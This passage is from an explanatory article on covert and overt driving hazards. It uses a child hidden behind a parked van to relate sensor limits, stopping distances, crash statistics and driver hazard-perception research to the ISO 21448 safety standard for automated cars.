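# Covert and overt hazards in driving: how automated cars should treat road users they cannot see

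## What a car can see, and how far it needs to stop

Drivers on ordinary streets have to allow for people they cannot see. Researchers who study drivers call a hazard covert when its source is or may be hidden and only the surroundings hint at it, and overt when the driver can watch it develop. Automated cars have even more difficulty with covert hazards, because their software works mainly from what the sensors detect, and the sensors cannot detect a person hidden behind a parked vehicle.

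A car is driving along a town street with a speed limit of 50 km/h, towards a van parked at the kerb. A child waiting to cross may be standing in front of the van, hidden from the car. Most parked vans hide nobody, but now and then one does, which can lead to a collision like the one in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, when a driverless car struck a child who had run out from behind an SUV.

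The van hides the child until very late. Suppose she stands half a metre ahead of the van and half a metre in from its outer side, and a sensor on the car's roof will pass 1.5 m clear of that side. The sensor can see her past the van's front corner only once it is within 2 m of her, measured along the street. By then the car's bonnet is roughly level with her. In practice, the car detects her when she steps out past the edge of the van, and the distance left depends on where the car is at that moment.

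### From sensors to planner

Automated cars usually carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and shape in enough detail to tell a child from a post, but they measure distance only indirectly and work poorly in darkness or glare. Lidar measures distances and outlines accurately by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed directly and copes with rain and fog, but its picture is coarse. Engineers often combine these sensors. *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas* (Andersson and Hellring, 2025), a master's thesis written with the car supplier Aptiv, describes a system that takes the speed of objects from radar and their position and orientation from laser measurements. None of the three sensors can reliably detect a road user hidden behind a van.

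The sensor data then pass through several stages of software. A detector identifies road users, such as cyclists and cars, and locates them. A prediction stage estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those estimates, the map and the traffic rules to choose the car's path and speed. Some developers train a single neural network to do several of these jobs.

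If the child hidden by the parked van never shows up in the sensor data, the detector has no child to detect, the prediction stage has no movement to estimate, and the planner receives the same input as it would for an empty street. This happens even when every stage works correctly. Unless the engineers have added a way to represent the space in front of the van as unseen, the car drives past at the speed it would choose if nobody were there.

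This matters most when no human is available to compensate. The engineering body SAE International rates driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as one mapped city, and reaches a safe stop on its own when something goes wrong, so nobody has to watch the road or take over.

### Why part of the street goes unseen

An unseen region is any part of the road scene that the sensors cannot currently observe. The child in front of the van is in one because an object blocks the line of sight, which engineers call occlusion. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) lists the common causes: fixed structures such as trees and buildings, other vehicles, and bends or crests in the road. It distinguishes static occlusion, caused by things that stay put, from dynamic occlusion, caused by another vehicle in traffic. Dynamic occlusion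 needs only a certain alignment of three vehicles, so it can arise almost anywhere and vanish a second later. The paper's standard case is a left turn at a junction, where a vehicle between the turning car and an oncoming car hides each from the other's driver.

Kahn and colleagues count parked cars as static, which is fair as far as movement goes. But one advantage of static objects is that a detailed map can list them beforehand, and a map made last month won't show a van that parked this morning. For planning purposes, a parked van is closer to a dynamic object than the label suggests.

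A car also cannot see some regions even when nothing blocks its view, because its sensors have a limited range and field of view. A forward-facing camera records nothing to the side. Darkness or heavy rain shortens a sensor's useful range. Lidar points also become more widely spaced with distance because, as Andersson and Hellring point out, the lasers sit at fixed angles to one another. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart are 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 35 cm apart at 100 m, so only one or two beams may reach a small child at 100 m.

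The car's own body also blocks a roof sensor's view of the ground right beside the doors and just in front of the bumper, so a toddler there can stay hidden even on an empty, well-lit street. Human drivers have similar blind zones. IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, has measured the size of the zone on each side of a car, the nearest point on the ground ahead that the driver can see, and the width of the view to the front.

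More sensors around the bodywork can cover most of the car's own blind spots, and better sensors or a lower speed can make up for short range. No sensor on the car can reliably show what is in front of the van, so the car has to allow for that hazard in how it drives. Missing a child who stands in full view is a different problem, because the sensors covered her part of the street but the software failed to recognise her.

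### The stopping distance

A car that has to stop first travels on at full speed while the system registers the child and the brakes begin to bite, and only then slows down. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

Let the child step out 10 m ahead, and let a be 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The highest speed at which the car still stops in time comes from setting d to 10 m and solving for v:

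v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

With a delay of 0.3 s, which would be quick even for an automated car, v = √(4.41 + 140) − 2.1, or about 9.9 m/s (36 km/h). With a delay of 1.5 s, a common assumption for a human driver who does not expect the child, v = √(110.25 + 140) − 10.5, or about 5.3 m/s (19 km/h).

Fast reactions nearly double the speed at which the car can pass the van and still stop. But even with no reaction delay, when the formula reduces to v = √(2ad), the highest safe speed for a distance of 10 m is 43 km/h, still below the limit on this street. The table gives the highest speed that allows a stop in time, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s² throughout.

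| Child appears at | No delay | 0.3 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 43 km/h | 36 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 60 km/h | 53 km/h | 33 km/h |

Above these speeds, the impact speed rises quickly. With the 0.3 s delay and 10 m to go, a car travelling at 40 km/h hits the child at about 20 km/h, and one travelling at 50 km/h hits her at about 38 km/h. With the 1.5 s delay, the car travelling at 50 km/h reaches her before it starts braking. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the maximum speed from which the car can stop in time with the 0.3 s delay falls from 36 km/h to 31 km/h.

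The formula assumes that the child stays in the car's path and that the car can only brake. She may run clear, or the car may be able to swerve into the next lane. But at 36 km/h the car covers 10 m in one second, which leaves little time for either.

Once the child has appeared, d is fixed, and t and a depend on the hardware, the tyres and the road. The planner could choose only the speed, and it had to do so before she appeared in the sensor data.

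### How often a parked vehicle blocks the view

A vehicle blocked the view in roughly one in four cases where a child was hurt on foot, and in about one in ten, perhaps fewer, where an adult was. These are shares of crashes, so they don't give the chance that any given van hides a child. Estimating that would also require counting all the vans that drivers passed without incident.

The most recent detailed figures come from *PKW–Fußgänger-Unfälle in Deutschland* (Brockmann and Unger, 2026), a study of German police records from 2021 to 2024. It was written for the Björn Steiger Stiftung, a foundation that works on rescue services and accident prevention. The figures cover crashes in towns in which a car killed or seriously injured someone crossing the road and the car driver was mainly to blame. Parked cars blocking the view were the cause in 28% of the 93 crashes with children under six,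 and in 21% of the 342 with children aged 6 to 14. For people aged 75 and over, the nearest category was crossing behind an obstruction, which accounted for 4%.

The figures for children are probably too low. The shares add up to about 100%, so each crash seems to have been given a single cause, and a child who ran out from between two parked cars could have been counted under "ran suddenly into the road", which accounts for 34% of the crashes with under-sixes. This overlap may be large. *Analysis of Pedestrian Crashes* (daSilva, Smith and Najm, 2003) found, in American data from 1995 to 1998, that where a pedestrian had darted into the road, a high percentage of drivers reported that something had obscured their vision. Another 18% of the German crashes with schoolchildren involved buses or trams, and a bus at a stop can also hide a child.

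In Brockmann and Unger's breakdown, the driver overlooked the child in 27% of the crashes involving children under six. A car that monitors the road constantly ought to prevent many of those. Constant monitoring would help much less in the 28% where parked cars blocked the view. Four-fifths of the serious crossing crashes in the study happened where the limit was 50 km/h, a speed from which no car can stop within 10 m.

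Scottish police data avoid the problem of competing causes because they record what the pedestrian was doing, and one of the options is crossing the road while "concealed by vehicle". The heading does not specify whether that vehicle was parked or standing in traffic. Transport Scotland's *Table 35 Reported child/adult pedestrian casualties in single vehicle accidents*, which covers injuries of every severity, lists an average of 151 of 538 child casualties a year (28%) under this heading in 2010–14, against 142 of 1,265 adults (11%). The share for children has hardly changed over time. It was 26% in 2004–08, when 970 children a year were hurt in single-vehicle crashes, and 26% again in 2017–21, when the number was 295 a year according to Transport Scotland's later edition. Whatever made the streets safer for Scottish children seems to have reduced casualties by about the same proportion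 whether or not a vehicle hid the child.

The figure for Great Britain as a whole looks much smaller. In the Department for Transport's pedestrian factsheet, part of *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), the factor "view obscured by stationary or parked vehicles" applies to 6% of the vehicles in fatal or serious collisions with pedestrians in 2020–24. That figure covers pedestrians of all ages, which lowers it. It also depends on the opinion of the police officer at the scene, who can choose up to six factors and often does so without much investigation, according to the factsheet. Officers recorded "ineffective observation" for 50% of the vehicles, and an officer who has already recorded that the driver failed to look may not also record that a parked vehicle blocked the view.

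*Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*, a driving-simulator study, gives older US figures second-hand. It cites the federal road safety agency NHTSA as reporting that, in 2005–09, something obscured the pedestrian from the driver's view in 13% of cases and 17% of pedestrian deaths.

The share of crashes linked to parking depends on how they are counted. According to slides from UDV, the German insurers' accident research unit, crashes that the police class as involving stationary traffic make up 4% of all injury crashes in towns and 5% of those involving pedestrians or cyclists. A finer police code, applied in Saxony-Anhalt, raises the second figure to 9%. When UDV's researchers read the original crash descriptions, it reached 18%. This last figure includes any crash connected with parking, such as when a driver pulls out of a space or opens a door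 into a cyclist's path, so it is not a measure of blocked views. UDV's *Parkende Autos gefährden Sicherheit von Fußgängern und Radfahrern* (2020), which announced the results, reports that the main danger is opening doors for cyclists and blocked views for pedestrians.

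## Overt and covert hazards in the study of human drivers

Psychologists have studied for decades how well human drivers allow for what they cannot see, such as a road user hidden by a parked van. The terms overt and covert hazard come from Willem Vlakveld, a researcher at the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. In his doctoral thesis, *Hazard anticipation of young novice drivers* (2011), he asked why newly licensed young drivers crash so often. They might be bad at predicting what will happen next, or they might predict it well enough but accept more risk than older drivers do.

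Vlakveld starts from the idea that drivers mostly set their own pace. They look where a hazard might come from and adjust their speed and position before anything has happened. He calls this skill hazard anticipation, and Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026) reproduce his definition in full in *Training for the unexpected*. The driver detects and recognises a situation that could lead to a crash, predicts how it might become an acute threat, feels some risk at that prediction, and acts to keep a margin large enough to avoid a crash if the threat becomes real. A driver can fail at any of these steps, for example by seeing the van without recognising a possible hazard, or by thinking of a child and still not slowing down.

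### Visible or hidden, latent or materialised

A latent hazard may or may not develop into a materialised one, which Vlakveld calls acute and which requires the driver to brake or steer immediately. Either kind can be visible or hidden. In the animated test clips of *A comparative study of two desktop hazard perception tasks* (Vlakveld, 2014), an overt latent hazard is a visible road user who could start to act dangerously, given the circumstances, and a covert latent hazard is a hidden road user who could be on a collision course.

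*An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control* (Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues, 2015) uses buses to illustrate both overt and covert hazards. The overt hazard is a pedestrian on the pavement who may dash across the road to catch a bus on the other side. The driver can see this pedestrian the whole time. The covert hazard is a passenger who may have just got off a bus and may walk out in front of it. The driver cannot see whether anyone is there.

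| | Latent | Materialised |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | The child stands on the kerb in full view | The child, in full view, steps into the car's path |
| Covert | A van is parked at the kerb, and a child may be standing in front of it | The child has started to run out, but the van still hides her |

The thesis has two more types of latent hazard, according to Nugter's summary in *The Effect of Driving Experience on Hazard Perception*, a master's thesis from Leiden. One is the precursor, such as brake lights several cars ahead, and the other is loss of control, for example through distraction or rain. Neither depends on whether a road user is hidden, so they are not in the table. Engineers who apply ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, use "hazard" differently, to mean dangerous behaviour by the car itself.

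### Definitions that disagree

Vlakveld counts a possible hidden road user as a hazard even if no one is there. In his thirteen clips, no one emerges from a hidden position, and none of the visible road users does anything dangerous. He chose this design because the usual test measures how fast people respond to a developing hazard, so it cannot cover hazards that never develop.

Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*, use "overt" and "covert" more narrowly. Their overt hazards stay in full view while they materialise, and their covert hazards are partly or completely blocked from view at the start but always appear later. In one covert clip, a pedestrian enters the lane in front of a bus at a stop, and in another, an obstacle beyond a long curve comes into view only when the car is close. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of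 hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, follow the same pattern in a driving simulator, where every hidden road user eventually appears.

If a hidden pedestrian comes out during an experiment, researchers can time the driver's response, but much of that time reflects how quickly the driver deals with someone who is now visible. If nobody comes out, researchers have to record where drivers look, whether they slow down, or what they were worried about. These measures capture anticipation better but are harder to score.

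Another disagreement concerns the bottom right cell of the table. *CH-LSTTM* (Yan, Huang and He, 2024), a classification of traffic hazards for driver training, combines the type of cue, the visibility of the hazard, the strength of the link between the two, and the time left until the hazard materialises. It excludes 24 of the 36 possible combinations as illogical. One of its rules is that a materialised hazard must be visible. This conflicts with Sun and Hua's account, in which covert hazards begin to materialise out of sight.

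Yan and colleagues are right that a driver cannot respond to a child who gives no sign of being there. But they also say that a hazard has materialised once the car is on a collision course with it, and a child running out from in front of the van is on that course before anyone can see her. It makes more sense to keep the fourth cell, because the driver loses braking time for as long as she is in it.

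David Crundall, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, divides hazards by the type of clue that precedes them. Ventsislavova and Crundall explain in *The hazard prediction test* that drivers can predict a "behavioural" hazard, such as a car ahead being driven erratically, from what it is already doing. An "environmental" hazard emerges from behind something, such as a parked truck or a blind bend, so only the surroundings hint at it.

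This division usually matches the one between overt and covert hazards. An exception is Vlakveld's example of a pedestrian who may run for the bus. She is visible, so the hazard is overt, but she may be walking along the pavement like anyone else, and the clue that she might run is the bus. Drivers therefore need to use the surroundings to anticipate some of the people they can see, as well as those they cannot.

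### Hard cases

Suppose the driver notices a pair of small shoes under the van. The hazard is covert on Sun and Hua's definition because most of the child is hidden. But the driver can now tell from the shoes that somebody is there, rather than having to guess from context. As with a child in plain view on the kerb, the driver doesn't know whether the child will step out, but here the driver also can't see which way the child is facing.

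If a ball rolls out past the van's bumper, the hazard is still covert because no child is visible, but the ball is much stronger evidence of a child than the van is. Driving instructors use this kind of cue. The Dutch online course Blikveld ("field of view"), evaluated for SWOV by van der Kint, Vlakveld and colleagues in *Evaluatie van de gevaarherkenningstraining ‘Blikveld’* (2022), includes a quiet street where a child's bicycle among the parked cars is a sign that a child may be playing nearby. A rolling ball is better evidence than the bicycle because something set it moving a few seconds ago, whereas the bicycle may have stood there all afternoon.

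A driver may lose sight of a pedestrian who was visible a second ago. In the SWOV researchers' simulator, children on a wide pavement disappear for a while behind a parked van. Judged only by what the driver can see at that moment, the hazard is covert. But the driver has good reason to believe that the children are there, and that belief should weaken only slowly. After one second they are almost certainly still behind the van, but after a minute they could be anywhere.

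The hardest case is a parked car whose occupant may open a door. The car and the door are in full view, but a headrest or dark glass may hide the occupant. The hazard is overt if its source is whatever would enter the driver's path, which is the door, but it may be covert if its source is the person. The door seems the better answer, as it is what a cyclist would hit. But a driver who can't see into the car still has to judge from context, such as whether the car has just pulled in, as with a covert hazard. A driverless car run by the company Zoox has collided with a door opened from a parked car.

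These cases suggest that "covert" usually means both that the driver cannot see the source of a hazard and that the driver is unsure whether there is one. With the shoes and the vanished children, the driver cannot see the person properly but has little or no doubt that someone is there. With the door, the driver can see the car but is unsure whether anyone is inside. An ordinary parked van is difficult for both people and software because of the doubt about whether anyone is behind it.

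### The possible child or the van

Yan and colleagues define a hazard as any object that is in the car's path, or will be if the car continues as it is. By that definition, a van with nobody in front of it hides no hazard, though the driver learns this only on passing it. Kuipers and colleagues define a latent hazard as a typical traffic situation that could escalate. By their definition, the situation beside the van is hazardous whether or not a child is there.

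The choice affects scoring. Many tests open a scoring window when the hazard begins to develop. Ventsislavova and Crundall point out that an excellent driver may spot a subtle clue and respond just before the window opens, which the test records as a miss. In the SWOV simulator, a glance towards an empty space in front of a van counts as a success.

When a parked van may hide a child, it is more useful to treat the possible child as the hazard and the van as the cue. The van can also be an overt hazard, since it may pull out. The driver's caution should be judged by what the driver could know on the approach, so slowing down is not a mistake just because nobody was behind the van.

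Covert hazards are almost everywhere, and a driver who treated them all as equally serious would crawl through every town. Vlakveld therefore had a panel of driving examiners choose one "high-priority" latent hazard for each clip, meaning a situation that looks harmless but that experienced drivers recognise as fairly likely to become dangerous. The choices rest on expert judgement, and nobody counted how often such situations do become dangerous.

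Yan and colleagues propose a formula for the probability of a hazard:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Here S is the sum of the link strengths of all the cues, and each link strength lies between −1 (the cue makes the hazard very unlikely) and 1 (very likely). With no cues, S is 0 and p is 50%. A single mildly positive cue, such as a parked van, pushes p above 50%, although most parked vans hide nobody. Getting p down to 1% requires an S of about −4.6, and therefore at least five strongly reassuring cues. The formula may help instructors explain that cues add up or cancel out, but its results are not realistic probabilities.

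### Slower responses to covert hazards

Sun and Hua tested whether the distinction matters to drivers. They recruited 40 novices, who had held a licence for nine months on average, and 35 drivers with an average of 13 years' experience. Participants watched 24 clips filmed from a car around Dalian, China, 12 with overt and 12 with covert hazards. They clicked a mouse as soon as they noticed a potential hazard. Afterwards they saw each clip again and rated the risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (unavoidable).

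The two sets of clips were reasonably well matched. In each, six hazards involved cars, three involved pedestrians, and one each involved a cyclist, a motorcyclist and an obstruction in the road. The average time between a hazard becoming detectable and becoming unavoidable was also similar.

Drivers missed more of the covert hazards and responded to them more slowly. The type of hazard had a large effect on speed, accounting for 44% of the variation in response times that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The equivalent figure for the share of hazards spotted was only 7%. Some of the difference in speed comes from the scoring, though. When a driver missed a hazard, Sun and Hua entered a very slow time, the average plus three standard deviations. Because drivers missed covert hazards more often, this made the covert times look longer.

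Drivers rated covert hazards as riskier than overt ones, the opposite of what Sun and Hua had expected. One explanation they offer is that drivers had too little time to watch a covert hazard develop and judge how likely a crash was. The drivers also gave their ratings during a replay, when they already knew that someone would appear from behind the bus, and this may also have affected the ratings. The ratings therefore don't show that drivers felt more at risk as they approached the bus.

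For covert hazards, drivers who gave higher ratings also tended to respond faster, with a correlation of −0.31. Sun and Hua conclude that the higher ratings led to the faster responses, but their data cannot support this. Drivers gave the ratings after they responded, and the ratings explained only 3.2% of the variation in response times, against 17.8% for driving experience. The correlation also disappeared when novices were considered alone.

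### Braking in a simulator

Wei and colleagues had drivers brake in a simulator, which is closer to real driving than clicking a mouse. The 35 participants, aged 21 to 32, drove along a six-lane city road with a 60 km/h limit. They met three overt and three covert hazards, each set consisting of a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist. The researchers counted a driver as braking if the pedal went beyond 5% of its full effect.

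| | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| Braked, all three scenarios | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Braked for the pedestrian | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Braked for the cyclist | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Braked for the car | 45.7% | 71.4% |
| Encounters classed as collisions | 1.9% | 18.1% |

(The three overt rates actually average 65.7%, so the total seems to be off by one driver.)

The braking rates probably don't mean that drivers notice covert hazards more often. In the overt car scenario, drivers who did not brake were travelling at 46 km/h on average, and those who braked at 59 km/h. Wei and colleagues found that drivers who didn't brake were generally going slowly or had already slowed down, and could pass safely. Many of them probably had no need to brake, so a low braking rate can be a sign of good anticipation.

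The study counted collisions in 2 of 105 overt encounters and 19 of 105 covert ones, but these figures appear to include close calls as well as crashes. The researchers counted an encounter as a collision if the time to collision, which is the distance to the other road user divided by the closing speed, was under 1.5 seconds when the driver braked. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 25 m in 1.5 seconds and needs about 20 m to stop once it is braking hard, so some of these drivers could still have stopped in time. The figures show that covert encounters more often left drivers very little time, but not how many people would have been hit.

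Differences between the scenarios also make the comparison harder to interpret. The overt car drives ahead in the next lane, signals for three seconds and then moves across, while the covert car comes out from behind a fence around roadworks near a junction. The overt cyclist changes lane to get round roadworks, while the covert cyclist rushes out from behind a bus. The covert events are more abrupt as well as hidden, and with only one scenario of each kind there is no way to tell whether abruptness or concealment made the difference. The pedestrian scenarios match most closely, since both pedestrians enter a crossing suddenly and the main difference is that trees hide one of them beforehand.

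Wei and colleagues also state that drivers brake earlier for overt hazards, but in their tests they found no significant difference in where drivers began to brake or how long they took to begin. Drivers did slow more sharply for covert hazards, by 0.2 m/s² on average.

In both experiments, drivers had less time to respond to someone who came into view late, as expected from the geometry of the parked van. Neither experiment tested whether drivers had already allowed for a hidden person who might never appear.

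### Does experience help more with hidden hazards?

If covert hazards call for a separate skill, experienced drivers might have a bigger advantage over novices with covert hazards than with overt ones, but the evidence is mixed. Sun and Hua found that experienced drivers responded faster to both kinds, with a slightly larger lead for overt hazards. A 2016 study by Crundall, as described by Ventsislavova and Crundall, found that environmental hazards, which emerge from behind something, separated experienced drivers from novices better than behavioural hazards did.

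The two studies gave drivers different tasks. Crundall used a prediction test, in which the video goes black just before the hazard develops and the viewer says what happens next. Viewers do well if they were looking at the right place at the right time. Tests of response speed also depend on how readily a viewer presses the button, and an expert may hold back because the event seems easy to handle. The prediction test is therefore a better measure of anticipation, although its clips, too, contain only hazards that develop.

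Studies of latent hazards that never materialise also give mixed results. In Vlakveld's 2014 test, professional drivers (instructors and examiners) did better than learners. On overt hazards, they were ahead only when participants named the most important hazard after the clip, not when participants marked hazards during it. Experience with computer games also affected scores on the marking task.

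The SWOV researchers later put the same clips into an online test with four overt and six covert hazards. The participants were 19 experienced drivers, 19 young drivers without hazard training and 18 who had taken the Blikveld course five months earlier.

| Average number correct | Untrained young drivers | Trained young drivers | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
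| Covert (out of 6) | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The experienced drivers did clearly better than the untrained young drivers on the overt hazards but barely better on the covert ones. Young drivers who had taken a 20-minute course beat the experienced drivers on the covert hazards. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so the evidence is thin, but it gives some reason to doubt that years of driving teach people to allow for what they cannot see. Most vans hide nobody, so a driver who ignores the possibility that one does seldom gets any feedback.

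Anticipation also seems to depend on following the scene as it unfolds. Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues showed experienced drivers the thirteen clips and interrupted some for five seconds while the drivers read words aloud. Drivers looked at fewer latent hazards than in uninterrupted clips when the video resumed two seconds before the hazard could have materialised, but the researchers found no such drop when it resumed four or six seconds before. The Dutch road authority commissioned the study because people in partly automated cars may have to take over suddenly. The researchers warn that a laboratory task cannot show how long the effect would last in real traffic.

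### Looking and slowing down

Drivers can learn quite quickly where to look. The best-known course is the Risk Awareness and Perception Training programme (RAPT), which the American researcher Donald Fisher and colleagues designed to teach drivers to spot objects that may hide a hazard. The SWOV researchers summarise the group's early simulator studies. Pradhan and colleagues found in 2005 that trained novices saw potential hazards earlier than untrained ones, and Pollatsek and colleagues found in 2006 that trained novices were twice as likely to look at a latent hazard.

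Blikveld works in a similar way. Participants watch the moments before a crash, write down everything that might happen next, and then see what did happen. To test the course, SWOV researchers had 39 drivers aged 18 to 23 drive the same simulated route twice. In between, 19 took the course and 20 watched ordinary traffic videos as a placebo. The route had eight latent hazards, none of which materialised. An eye tracker recorded whether each driver looked towards each hazard for at least a fifth of a second. The researchers dropped one hazard because the two people scoring the recordings could not agree on who had looked at it.

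The share of hazards that the trained drivers looked at rose from 64% to 86%, while the placebo group's share rose from 62% to 67%. For covert hazards, the trained group rose from 62% to 82% and the placebo group stayed at 60%. The overall effect was statistically significant. The separate effects for overt and covert hazards were in the same direction but not significant, which isn't surprising with so few people.

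Drivers who look towards a hidden place do not reliably slow down for it. The researchers could compare speeds in four of the situations, since a bend or a traffic light dictated the speed in the others. The trained drivers slowed more than the placebo group in only one, where parked vehicles hid a side road. They did not slow more for a parked car signalling to pull out, a bus that hid pedestrians near a crossing, or the van that hid the children.

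Several features of the study may help explain this result. The course did not explicitly teach people to slow down, some participants found it hard to hold a steady speed in the simulator, and in one of the situations everyone was already driving slowly after a sharp bend. The study also compared groups, so it does not show whether the drivers who looked at the van were the ones who slowed down. Other studies have had conflicting results. Fisher and colleagues found in 2006 that trained drivers approached hazards at the same speed as untrained ones, while separate studies by Crundall and colleagues and by Nakamura and colleagues found lower speeds after training.

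Looking still helps, because a driver who is already watching the corner of the van may start braking sooner. If the delay before braking fell from 1.5 to 0.75 seconds, the highest speed that allows a stop within 10 m, with hard braking on a dry road, would rise from 19 to about 28 km/h. At 50 km/h, the driver would hit the child even with the shorter delay.

Reviews that Kuipers and colleagues cite agree that training improves hazard perception immediately afterwards, but whether it prevents crashes in the long run is less certain. The University of Groningen's *Short course enables novice drivers to anticipate traffic hazards* (2011) suggested that the simulator course in Vlakveld's thesis could be added to standard driving lessons if its effect proved lasting. Vlakveld had tested his participants within an hour of the training.

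Kuipers and colleagues followed this up with records of 2,372 learners who trained on simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had about four hours of hazard training, partly based on Vlakveld's scenarios and including virtual crashes. These learners looked around better at simulated junctions, needed fewer lessons on the road and passed their driving test more often at the first attempt. After they got their licences, though, their violations, errors and accidents were no different from those of the other learners, in the first year or in the most recent one.

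Whether drivers received the training depended on their driving school's equipment, not on random assignment, and they reported their own later outcomes in a questionnaire. Crashes are also rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Kuipers works for Green Dino, which supplied the training, but if anything that makes a disappointing result more believable.

Kuipers and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing hazard awareness from the general habit of keeping a safety margin. Hazard awareness, knowing where to look and how to respond to a particular threat, is a skill that people can learn in lessons. The habit of keeping a safety margin depends more on emotion and motivation, and lessons in spotting hazards may hardly change it. The researchers suggest teaching learners to keep larger margins while they are still driving under supervision. For example, learners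 would drive past a parked van more slowly, including on the many days when nobody is behind it.

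## Hidden road users in safety-of-the-intended-functionality analysis

Engineers have to decide in advance on an automated car's habits, such as passing every parked van slowly, and then argue that the result is safe enough. The standard for that argument is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as its engineers built it but is inadequate.

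The standard covers systems that depend on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless cars. It does not cover cyberattacks or faults such as a broken sensor. ISO's second edition, which has the same scope, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Faults and inadequate designs

An older standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles. Functional safety*, 2018), deals with malfunctions, in which a system departs from the behaviour its engineers specified. An example is a brake controller that ignores a command.

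ISO 26262 assumes that the specified behaviour is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, illustrates this with potholes. If nobody wrote a requirement to slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, and the analysis produces no safety measure against it. The same applies to a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. If the specification only requires the car to keep to the speed limit and brake for pedestrians it detects, a car that passes the van at 50 km/h is meeting its specification.

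The least critical grade under ISO 26262, QM (quality management), brings no special safety requirements, and it can also mislead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when the software classifies the road as suitable. Unintended activation got the grade QM because the driver stays responsible for the car, but a SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. A component that tracks unseen regions could easily be graded QM too, since it does nothing dangerous by itself.

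### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 uses a cause-and-effect model that begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the system that may have no effect for thousands of kilometres. There are two kinds. A specification insufficiency means that engineers specified the system inadequately, for example with incomplete rules for the distance cruise control keeps from the car ahead. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range.

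A triggering condition is a feature of the scenario that activates the weakness. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The sign and the circumstances that make it confusing are the triggering condition, the poor recognition is a performance insufficiency, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. That behaviour creates a SOTIF hazard, or potential source of harm, which here is a car that has slowed without reason in fast traffic. Harm follows only if the scenario allows it, for example because another car is close behind, and nobody involved prevents the crash.

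The standard does not define hazardous behaviour, although the whole model depends on it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a specific action of the vehicle that unfolds over time, is visible from outside as movement, and leads to at least one hazard. Passing a van too fast fits this definition, even though it does not look unusual to a bystander.

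For the parked van, the steps are as follows.

| Step | In the van scene |
|---|---|
| Specification insufficiency | Nobody specified how the car should treat space that its sensors cannot see into |
| Triggering condition | A parked van hides a place where a child could be standing |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car approaches and passes at 50 km/h |
| SOTIF hazard | The car is moving too fast to stop for anyone who steps out |
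| Condition in which the hazard can do harm | A child is there and steps out 10 m ahead |
| Failure to avert the crash | The car brakes at once but too late, and the child cannot get clear |
| Harm | The car injures the child |

By the fourth row, the car has already behaved hazardously and the SOTIF hazard exists. If the space in front of the van is empty, the last three steps never happen.

### Why the hidden child is not the hazard

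Vlakveld would call the possible child a covert latent hazard. In ISO 21448, a hazard has to come from the behaviour of the vehicle, so the child is a condition of the scenario. This difference can cause confusion when driver researchers and safety engineers work together. If asked to list the hazards on a street, the researchers would name parked vans and school gates, while the engineers would name excessive speed and late braking.

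Engineers also disagree about what a hazard is. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives both the ISO 26262 definition, which requires a malfunction, and that of the safety engineer Clifton Ericson. For Ericson, a hazard consists of a dangerous element, something that sets it off, and a target. The moving car's energy would be the dangerous element and the child the target, so the hazard would be incomplete without her. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of tracing accidents to unsafe interactions between parts of a system. Its handbook, as reported in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment.

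| Vocabulary | Where the hidden child belongs |
|---|---|
| Driver research | She is the hazard |
| ISO 26262 | She is part of the situation, and no hazard exists unless the car malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | She is a condition under which the hazard can do harm |
| Ericson | She is the target, and therefore part of the hazard |
| STPA handbook | She is part of the worst-case environment |

The wording in ISO 21448 is useful for hidden road users because it treats the car's behaviour as the hazard. Developers can control the car's speed, but not whether a child is in the street. The SOTIF hazard also exists on every fast approach to a place where someone could be hidden, so engineers can find it in recordings of uneventful drives.

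### The hidden pedestrian as a case study

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, analyze almost the same scene in *What's Really Different with AI?* Their automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles on a straight city road with one lane in each direction. A pedestrian between two of the vehicles is about to step into its path.

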